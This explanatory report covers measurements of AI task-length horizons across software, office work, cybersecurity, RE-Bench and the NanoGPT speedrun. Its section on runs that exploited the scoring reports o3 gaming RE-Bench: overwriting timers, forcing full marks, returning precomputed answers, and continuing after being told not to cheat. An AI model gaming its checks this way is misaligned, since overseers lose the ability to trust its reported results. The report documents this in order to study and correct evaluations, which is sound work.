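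METR tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding the true relationship between video length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that labels the parts of each video a viewer needs to see. Each doubling in the length of those parts lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video requires roughly as many steps as a question about a short one. A long programming task, by contrast, has more steps at which the agent can go wrong.

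Even within software, a task's price can also be a poor guide to its difficulty for an AI model. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs and the fees clients paid for them, METR found no significant relationship between a job's fee and the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. This surprised METR because the jobs seem to need the same skills as the tasks in HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, where the time a human needs predicts a model's success well.

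The link between task length and difficulty can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, longer questions seemed harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on long questions as on short ones. The questions it still got wrong shared some trait other than length, or perhaps had faulty answer keys, so its horizon on this benchmark means little.

The same problem affects the broadest horizon series from 2026. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation and turned them into about 12,000 specific assignments that a worker might receive. They gave each assignment to five of 41 language models. Experienced workers estimated how long each assignment would take and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager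 would accept the answer without edits.

By this standard, the length of tasks the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months between spring 2024 and autumn 2025. That is near the fast end of METR's range for other domains. Under stricter quality standards, task length doubled faster, every 2.4 months for average work and every 1.6 months for superior work.

These doubling times are short mainly because success depends so little on task length. In this study, a tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, well below METR's minimum of 0.25. When the curve is this flat, a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length at which models succeed half the time. The doubling time is the slope divided by the monthly gain in log-odds, so a slope of 0.08 and a doubling time of 2.7 months imply a gain of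 0.03 a month. A slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months, as in METR's suite, imply a gain of 0.15 a month. Office work therefore had a shorter doubling time than METR's suite, even though the models' log-odds of success on tasks of a fixed length rose a fifth as fast.

On office tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to 70% in those 15 months. At METR's slope and a four-month doubling time, it would have reached about 93%. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, because an almost flat curve can give a very short doubling time even when models have hardly improved.

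The team thinks the slope is flatter than METR's because office work is more varied and has fewer fixed right answers than software. But the slope for computing and mathematical occupations was 0.29 per tenfold increase, close to the overall figure, so subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The form of the test may matter more. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, answers were limited to 700 words, and the models never had to open a file or recover from an earlier mistake. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve, though the team calculated that the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference.

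### The limits of METR's comparison

Some of METR's horizons are longer than any task in the benchmark. For example, METR puts the hardest LiveCodeBench problems at no more than 80 minutes, so any longer horizon on that benchmark is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

Missing public scores can also distort estimated growth rates. LiveCodeBench's earliest result is for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would have scored much better, so the trend may start too low and make later growth look too fast. Different teams also ran models on the same benchmark with different tools and supporting software, which may account for some of the apparent progress.

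METR says its sample may also favour domains where horizons are growing fast, because researchers may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, involve skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out. In its current guidance, METR says that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude.

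METR's comparison has no separate line for machine-learning engineering, which appears only as part of METR's software suite. The horizons for operating desktop programs and writing code differed about fiftyfold, even though both are done on a computer. Research engineering is closer to programming than to operating desktop programs, but its horizon could still have been several times longer or shorter without changing METR's software line much.

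### Cybersecurity

Several groups besides METR have measured horizons in cybersecurity, so comparisons with this domain depend less on METR's choices. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the longest-running official series. In its tasks, an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, for example by working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

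AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the 50% horizon on these tasks rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. It put the doubling time at no more than about eight months, using experts' estimates of how long the tasks take.

In the same report, the best models' success rate on AISI's own software tasks that take people at least an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. If METR's slope of 0.6 applies, the horizon doubled at least four times in about 20 months, or once every five months or less. Software horizons may therefore have grown faster than cyber horizons in AISI's tests, although the periods don't match exactly.

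Later estimates show faster growth. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes two internal estimates. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 50% and 80% horizons were both doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason step by step before answering first appeared. Part of this change comes from starting the trend later, which also shortens METR's doubling times.

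Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of faster growth or a single jump, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

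AISI's horizons depend heavily on that limit, which AISI sets at 2.5 million tokens per task so that results for old and new models are comparable. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Newer models also benefit more from larger budgets, so a fixed limit may hide some of their improvement. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, and it has only a few expert times for the six longest.

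AISI also estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This is a closer comparison of growth rates than is possible with METR's own study, because the success rate and starting date match. The 4.2 months for software is close to the 4.7 months for cybersecurity, and it falls within the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI's cybersecurity estimate takes when any one model is left out. However, METR's suite contains some cybersecurity tasks, so a little of the agreement comes from overlap.

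AISI's doubling times for cybersecurity (4.7 months) and software (4.2 months) are closer to each other than two estimates from METR's software suite alone. METR estimates a doubling time of 2.9 months (89 days) since 2024 for the 50% horizon in TH1.1, while AISI's 4.2 months is for the 80% horizon, with a later starting date and more models. Comparing METR's 2.9 months for software with AISI's 4.7 months for cybersecurity would show a large difference in growth, but much of it would come from the choice of success rate and period.

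Independent researchers have found that horizons grow at similar rates across domains but differ greatly in length. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks with tasks ranging from half a second to 25 hours. He found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models. METR estimated a horizon of 94 minutes on software tasks for OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025.

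Much of this gap may come from the human times. Peters estimated the length of other tasks mainly by reference to the human times from one benchmark. When a reader questioned those times, he agreed that they were hard to compare with other human times and said this could be a significant reason why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. He also gave each model a single attempt at each task.

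A hacking contest in March 2025 gave a horizon of about an hour, ten times the length that Peters found a few months later. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes how two AI teams entered four agents in the contest, Cyber Apocalypse, which had 8,129 registered human teams. The best agent finished in the top 10% of all teams and the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge. The horizon is based on how long the median participant took to solve challenges that agents could also solve, and a specialist would probably have needed less than an hour. The challenges and agents also differed from those behind Peters's result.

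A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, involved ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found cybersecurity horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

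| Series | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber, November 2025 estimate | Since early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI cyber, February 2026 estimate | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Peters, cyber | Five years to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
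| METR software data, as AISI estimated it | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

METR's software horizon for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, four times the Lyptus figure. If horizons double every 5.7 months, that gap is a lag of about 11 months. But Lyptus limited the models to two million tokens per task, while METR aims to give agents enough tokens that more would not help. Some of the lag is therefore probably due to the token limit rather than to a difference in skill.

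More recent cyber results don't include a time horizon. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended.

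AISI called the rate of progress since April 2026 striking and saw no evidence that it would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). However, the result can't extend AISI's trend line because it lacks a human completion time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, but these are the agents' running times, and using them would give the weaker model the longer horizon. The five months AISI spent designing and building the network can't be used as the human time either, since breaking into a network is a different task from building one.

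## RE-Bench: agents and experts given the same hours on machine-learning problems

AISI's simulated network has no human completion time, but METR's RE-Bench has human results for every problem. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave agents and machine-learning experts the same research-engineering problems and compared their scores after equal amounts of time. The problems are open-ended, because a participant can always try for a faster program or a more accurate model.

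### The seven environments

An environment in RE-Bench is a problem together with its instructions, files and scoring program. There are seven:

| Environment | The problem |
|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that finetunes a language model run faster without changing the result |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast code for a graphics processor that computes running totals of a list of numbers |
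| Fix Embedding | Restore a language model with scrambled word representations |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best balance of model size and training steps for a large run, using only small runs |
| Restricted MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words, using only a few of PyTorch's operations |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into a good chatbot through reinforcement learning |
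| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write a program that gets GPT-3.5 to solve as many contest problems as possible in the programming language Rust |

Ecosyste.ms' *RE-Bench*, an index page for METR's published task files, gives the chatbot and Rust problems as its two examples.

The score depends on speed in the first two environments, and on the quality of a model or prediction or the number of problems solved in the others. Contestants can usually check their score as they work to see whether a change helped. In the Scaling Law Experiment they can't, so they have to judge for themselves whether their prediction is good.

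### Speeding up a fine-tuning script

In Optimize LLM Foundry, contestants receive a script that finetunes a model in about 300 seconds. They must make it faster while keeping the trained model's weights (the numbers it has learned) essentially the same. They might measure which steps take longest, remove repeated work and keep the processors busier, checking after each change that the weights still match. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the scoring program times the new script and compares the resulting weights with those from the original, allowing a small difference.

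A person also wrote a reference solution for comparison. It takes 94 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the document released with that model.

Seconds can't be averaged with the number of contest problems solved, so RE-Bench puts all results on a common scale. The starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1:

normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

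A score above 1 is possible because the reference solution is good but not the best that anyone could write. The size of the score depends on how the formula treats running time. It could count seconds saved, or it could use the logarithm of the time, so that every halving earns the same number of points:

| Running time | Score from seconds saved | Score from the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds (start) | 0 | 0 |
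| 150 seconds | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 94 seconds (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 47 seconds | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| 1 second | 1.45 | 4.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's running time to 47 seconds, half that of the reference solution. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human baseline score, but neither formula gives a normalised score of 2. Running time also depends on the processors, so scores from different laboratories are comparable only if they used equivalent hardware.

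### The experts' results

Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts, about ten attempts per environment. The expert scored above zero in 82% of attempts (about 58) and matched or beat the reference solution in 24% (about 17). The roughly 13 attempts that scored zero produced no measurable improvement on the starting solution.

A score of 1 is therefore well above what a typical expert achieves in a working day. Developers report scores relative to the reference solution, so readers of later results could easily mistake 1 for average human performance. Averages for single environments are also imprecise, because with only ten attempts, one exceptional result of 1.5 adds 0.15 to the average.

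### One long attempt or several short ones

A contestant with 32 hours can make one long attempt, or make 16 two-hour attempts and submit the best. Researchers call the second approach best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of reaching some score, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one reaches it is:

P(best of k reaches the score) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

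Suppose an agent matches the reference solution in one two-hour attempt out of ten:

| Total budget | Number of two-hour attempts | Chance that the best one matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | 10% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 34% |
| 32 hours | 16 | 81% |

A larger budget gives the agent more chances, though it works no better in any single attempt. Splitting the budget into separate attempts helps most when results vary a lot between attempts and a contestant gains little by continuing with the same one. Both are often true of agents, which can make quick progress and then get stuck on a poor approach. A person who starts again still remembers the previous attempt, and a new person needs time to read the code.

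The experts' 32-hour results also combine separate attempts. Each attempt lasted eight hours, so the 32-hour result is the best of four attempts, usually by four different people. Taking the best result selects for skill as well as luck. One expert working on the same problem for 32 hours might have done better or worse.

Best-of-k also requires a way to tell which attempt is best. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind ran its agent 24 times on each problem, with two hours per run, then repeatedly drew random samples of 16 runs and recorded the best score in each sample. For the Scaling Law Experiment, it used the average score instead, because the agent can't see its scores on that problem and so can't identify its best prediction.

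With only 24 runs, the estimate depends heavily on one or two unusually good ones. If a sample can include the same run more than once, as is usual with this method, the best run appears in about half of all samples, and at least one of the best two appears in about three-quarters.

### The first contest

Wijk and colleagues tested several leading models of 2024 with different agent designs and ways of splitting the time. The best agents compared with the experts as follows:

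| Total time for each side | The best agents' score |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | About four times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | Slightly below the experts' score |
| 32 hours | About half the experts' score |

The experts' scores therefore overtook the agents' at a budget of a little under eight hours. The experts gained more than the agents from extra time. The ratio of the experts' score to the agents' roughly doubled with each doubling of the budget from 2 to 8 hours, then grew by about 40% with each doubling from 8 to 32 hours.

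The fourfold ratio at two hours overstates the agents' lead. Scores start from zero, so an agent that scores 0.4 does four times as well as experts who score 0.1, even if most of those experts have spent the time reading code and are about to make rapid progress. The experts were also planning for eight hours of work, and might have chosen quicker fixes if they'd had only two. Finally, the comparison is between the best of several agents and experts in general. The experts' longer planning horizon and the selection of the best agent both favour the agents and make the crossover later.

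### Why the crossover is not a horizon

A crossover budget and a 50% horizon are both measured in hours, but the crossover budget comes from comparing the average scores of agents and experts given equal time, while the horizon depends on how often an agent reaches a fixed score. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders.

Suppose that experts average 0.60 after eight hours, and that this average is the pass mark, as it is when METR includes RE-Bench in its success curve. Two imaginary agents get these results:

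| | Average at 2 hours | Average at 4 hours | Average at 8 hours | Crossover | Eight-hour attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | — | — |
| Agent A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | About 7 hours | 0% |
| Agent B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 | About 5 hours | 60% |

Agent A scores 0.55 on every eight-hour attempt. It stays ahead of the experts for about seven hours but never passes, so its horizon is far below eight hours. Agent B passes six attempts out of ten with a score of 0.65 and scores zero on the rest. Its average is low, so the experts overtake it after about five hours. But with a slope of 0.6, its 60% success rate on eight-hour tasks gives a horizon of about 13 hours.

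The actual results from 2024 show a similar disagreement. The crossover was close to eight hours, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1 had software horizons of 29 and 39 minutes and passed only about one RE-Bench run in ten. Treating the crossover as a horizon would have made the research engineering horizon seem more than ten times as long as the software one.

A time budget, unlike a horizon, also includes the agent's own running time. A model that works twice as fast can try more ideas in two hours, which can move the crossover later, but its horizon stays the same if it succeeds on the same tasks. An agent may also have no crossover, because it may outscore experts at every budget tested. A related measure, the expenditure horizon, compares agents and people at equal spending instead of equal time.

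### Runs that exploited the scoring

A scoring program can have loopholes, and RE-Bench gives agents a strong reason to look for them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes runs in which OpenAI's o3 raised its score by tampering with the scoring or copying a stored answer. The web version of *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* gives the number of runs in which METR found an exploit or an attempted one:

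| Environment | Runs with an exploit | What o3 did |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize a Kernel | 6 of 24 | Overwrote the timer or copied the scoring program's answer |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 12 of 28 | Made the scoring program always give full marks, or looked for leaked solutions |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 of 21 | Worked out the result in advance and stored it, so that the script seemed very fast |
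| RE-Bench total | 39 of 128 | |

The total leaves out Restricted MLM, where models often used forbidden operations and got very high scores. METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule.

In one run on a kernel task, o3's code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it without doing any of the required calculation. The code also turned off a step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish. As a result, it seemed to produce the answer in almost no time.

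Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, where METR found them in 0.7% of runs. METR suggests that the model found loopholes more easily because it could see the scoring code, which may also have prompted it to look for them. RE-Bench is also harder, and its agents used different supporting software.

Part of the difference may come from how METR searched for exploits. On RE-Bench, its staff looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run in the three environments where they had found exploits. On HCAST, they relied on another language model to flag runs for review. When METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), each missed exploits that the other found. METR also counted failed attempts, including runs in the Rust environment where o3 tried to read answers that did not exist.

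Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this behaviour. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to exploit the scoring followed the user's intentions, and o3 answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat on Optimize LLM Foundry made almost no difference, and it still exploited the scoring in most runs. METR knows of only one case of a person doing something similar on its tasks, although people earned more for higher scores.

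METR excludes the successful exploits it finds from its reported results, but best-of-k scoring magnifies the effect of any it misses. If 5% of runs contained an unnoticed successful exploit, 56% of sets of 16 runs would include at least one, and the exploit's score would probably be the one used for the set. On a logarithmic scale, a fine-tuning script that appears to finish in one second scores 4.9. One such result would outweigh several legitimate ones when scores are averaged across environments.

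This matters for Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on Optimize LLM Foundry, the environment in which METR found exploits in all of o3's runs. Google DeepMind does not mention checking for exploits there. But the script's 47-second runtime looks more like a real improvement than the use of a stored answer, which would probably have made the script appear to finish much sooner.

### Pass rates in 2025 and 2026

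Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* collects pass-or-fail results from METR's published run logs. The table below compares these results with each agent's software horizon and the success rate that horizon predicts on eight-hour tasks, assuming a slope of 0.6. The horizons for o1 and o3 come from TH1, and the others come from TH1.1.

| Agent | 50% software horizon | Predicted success at 8 hours | RE-Bench runs passed |
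|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 39 minutes | 10% | 7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | About 3.5 hours | 33% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 41% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 59% | 97% |

The first three agents passed about as many runs as expected from their software horizons, so agents seem to have been about as good at research engineering as at general software work up to mid-2025. The two Claude models did much better than expected, even though Opus 4.6's RE-Bench results help raise its horizon and therefore the number of passes expected of it.

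Other developers' recent models scored much lower. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed 35% of runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in the same month as Opus 4.6, passed 25%. All three scored below the older GPT-5. The jump to 97% is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's models, or about how well these problems suit them, than about a sudden advance in research engineering across the industry.

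The pass rates also depend on how they are calculated. Stanford AIMS Lab's figures appear to be shares of all runs, so a problem that METR ran more often counts for more. METR's averages were 40% for o3 on all seven problems and 40% for Opus 4.5 on the five that METR kept in TH1.1.

The choice greatly affects the growth rate. At a slope of 0.6, a rise from 19% to 62% in the seven months between o3 and Opus 4.5 would mean that the horizon doubled every 2.3 months. METR's averages would mean no growth, though they cover different sets of problems. RE-Bench's problems are too few and too similar in length to give a useful doubling time for research engineering.

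### Scores above the reference solution

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to check whether its models are nearly able to automate the work of a research team. The company leaves out the GPT-2 and Rust problems, which need internet access, and gives the agent 32 hours, split into 16 attempts, on each of the other five.

Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of the five problems and scored roughly twice as high on the other two, Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment. Its overall average was 1.04, slightly better than the reference solutions. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 1.27 in Deep Think mode, in which the model does more reasoning before it answers.

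Splitting the budget across runs largely explains how Gemini 3 Pro could average 1.04 with a pass rate of only 35% in METR's logs. If every run had an independent 35% chance of passing, a set of 16 would almost certainly include a pass. Real runs on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, which reduces the benefit, but the best of 16 will still usually be much better than a typical run.

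Google DeepMind judged that both models remained below its alert threshold, which must therefore be higher than 1.27. It reasons that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. A high score is weaker evidence that a model would speed up progress, because the model could still be poor at the rest of a researcher's job. For *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), released in May, the company relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety results and published no new RE-Bench score.

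### Whether the crossover has moved

The crossover has probably moved past eight hours for at least one agent. Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' eight-hour average in 97% of its runs, so its average is very likely above theirs, unless its runs took much longer than eight hours. Most other agents in METR's logs matched or beat the experts' average in less than half of their runs, so the same argument doesn't apply to them.

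At 32 hours, the agent has to beat the best of four expert attempts. If each attempt has a 24% chance of matching the reference solution, as the experts' results suggest, the best of four will match it 67% of the time. By this rough estimate, the typical 32-hour expert score is at least 1, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27. In 2024, the best agents scored half as much as the experts with 32 hours, so most of that gap has probably closed. The estimate can't show which side is now ahead, because it treats all seven problems as equally hard and Google DeepMind used only five.

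The pass-or-fail version of RE-Bench no longer measures the strongest agents well, though it still separates weaker ones. The 97% pass rate for Opus 4.6 corresponds to 38 passes in 39 runs. With a slope of 0.6, this would give a horizon of about 535 hours, and one more failure would cut it to about 230. Raw scores still leave room for improvement, since an agent can always make a script faster. But they can't show where agents and experts cross over beyond eight hours in a single attempt, because no expert worked on a problem for longer than that.

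## Making model training faster: the NanoGPT speedrun and Anthropic's training-code task

The experts in RE-Bench stopped after eight hours, but volunteers have spent far longer on a similar problem. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Each contestant starts from the previous record holder's code. METR estimates that contestants spent about 1,650 hours on their records between May 2024 and April 2026, so an agent that starts from a recent record has to improve code that skilled people have already improved many times.

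### The contest and its records

The model has 124 million weights, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Contestants train it on web text until its loss on text excluded from training falls to 3.28. They must use eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors, but they may change the model's design, the code that runs on the processors, and the optimizer, which is the rule for updating the weights.

Training took 45 minutes when the NanoGPT speedrun began. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds by that autumn. By April 2026, they had set 82 records and brought the time below 90 seconds.

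In an April note, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques 3.0 times, and new inventions 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these gains account for the 31-fold improvement up to that point. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of later records. That invention was Muon, an optimizer that developers later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2. Other improvements may work only at small scale.

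Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, but many human records from the same period weren't deep either. METR also couldn't tell how much people had guided the agents or how many attempts had failed.

### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) proposed a way to compare agents with people on problems like this one. An agent's expenditure horizon is the amount of money that buys the same improvement whether one spends it on the agent or on human labour. Finding it takes three steps:

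1. Estimate what people charge for each further improvement. If a 1% speed-up costs c dollars, then x dollars of human labour buys a speed-up of x/c per cent.
2. Run the agent and record its best verified speed-up, A(x), after each amount of spending x. The spending includes both the language model and the processors that run its experiments.
3. Find where the agent's curve falls to the human line. The expenditure horizon E satisfies A(E) = E/c.

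With c at $2,500, an imaginary agent might compare with people as follows:

| Spending | Speed-up from human labour | Speed-up from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| $2,500 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.2% |

This agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500. It is the better buy below that amount, and people are the better buy above it.

The method assumes that agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, leaving few for a second run, so paying for two runs doesn't double the gain. People pick more slowly but can reach higher. An agent that stayed ahead of people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon, just as it would have no crossover budget in RE-Bench.

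### What a 1% speed-up costs people

METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records:

| Record | Speed-up | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

Most of the time went into ideas that failed. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each record from its code and discussion. These estimates averaged 10 hours per 1% but were too low on the six records, so METR multiplied them by 1.58 to get about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

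The correction alone is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62, equivalent to 11 to 26 hours per 1%. METR also left out about 500 hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contestants reported. Counting either this time or the time of people who tried and never set a record could double the human hours per 1%.

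METR also left out the contestants' computing costs, although it counted the agents'. This omission matters less, because each of the two spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

Despite these uncertainties, the effort needed for a 1% speed-up seems to have stayed about the same as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. A straight line is therefore a reasonable way to represent human progress over a short range, though METR doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider one.

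### Six agents and the fastest code

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the contestants' improvements. It gave agents based on four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the code from before each of 19 known records. The agents struggled, even with detailed descriptions of what to do.

In 2026 METR instead asked six models for new improvements. They started from the code for record 78, set in March, which trains the speedrun's model in 85.56 seconds. In earlier trials from record 12, agents had copied later records from memory, but none of the models METR questioned showed knowledge of any record after 78. Each run could last five days, use 32 H100s and cost up to $10,000. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost.

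GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the code again. Because training times vary slightly, an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest result is partly selecting lucky runs. Suppose a single run's time has a standard deviation of 0.5%, which averaging eight runs reduces to about 0.18%. If an agent tests 650 changes this way and none has any effect, the fastest will still look like an improvement of about 0.55%. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of its code, although many were closely related. METR therefore reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times.

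After these checks, GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Spending the same $10,000 on people would have made training 4% faster, at METR's estimated rate. The expenditure horizons were zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 and between $600 and $3,300 for the other four models.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gains and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by measuring where each training step spent its time. He rejected a change that stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, because it was tuned too closely to this contest. If only acceptable changes counted, Opus 4.8's final gain would be about 0.9%, and its expenditure horizon could be at most $2,250. The agents were at a disadvantage because record 78 already contained some improvements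 by other agents.

METR also recalculated the horizons with different human costs. Dividing each horizon by the cost of a 1% speed-up gives the speed-up at which the two curves cross, which the table below lists as the gain.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Gain at the crossing | GPT-5.5 horizon | Gain at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
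| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

METR expected changes in the human cost to affect the gain at the crossing less than the horizon. That holds between $2,500 and $10,000 per 1% speed-up, where the agents' curves are nearly flat. But if people can achieve a 1% speed-up for $1,000, the agents fall behind almost immediately. The estimate for Opus 4.8 at $10,000 per 1% exceeds the spending limit for a run, so it presumably relies on extending the curve past that limit.

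### Why $3,300 is not a 22-hour task horizon

Dividing Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon by the $150 hourly wage gives 22 hours. Because the expenditure horizon depends on prices, this figure is not directly comparable to METR's software horizons, which depend on whether the agent succeeds.

Suppose a hypothetical agent always finds a 1% speed-up and then stops, while people need about 16 hours for the same improvement. If the agent costs $400 to run, it beats people at that budget, and they catch up at $2,500, or 17 hours of wages. If processor prices rise so that the same run costs $4,000, people are ahead at every budget and the expenditure horizon falls to zero, even though the agent is just as capable and still succeeds at the 16-hour task.

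METR calls the conversion awkward because most of the agents' spending was on experiments, and an hour of processor time has no natural equivalent in hours of human work. The expenditure horizon here also comes from a single problem.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Agents look far more capable on a test that Anthropic runs on each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by about 3x on average in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic reported these results for its own models.

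Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that the result doesn't mean real training runs are 52 times faster. It recommends comparing models with each other and with people on the same task.

A rough conversion into human time is possible with one assumption, that each doubling of speed takes a person as long as the one before. A 4x speed-up is two doublings, so each takes two to four hours:

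| Result | Speed-up | Doublings of speed | Human time under this assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 3x | 1.6 | 3 to 6 hours |
| Skilled researcher | 4x | 2 | 4 to 8 hours |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 52x | 5.7 | 11 to 23 hours |

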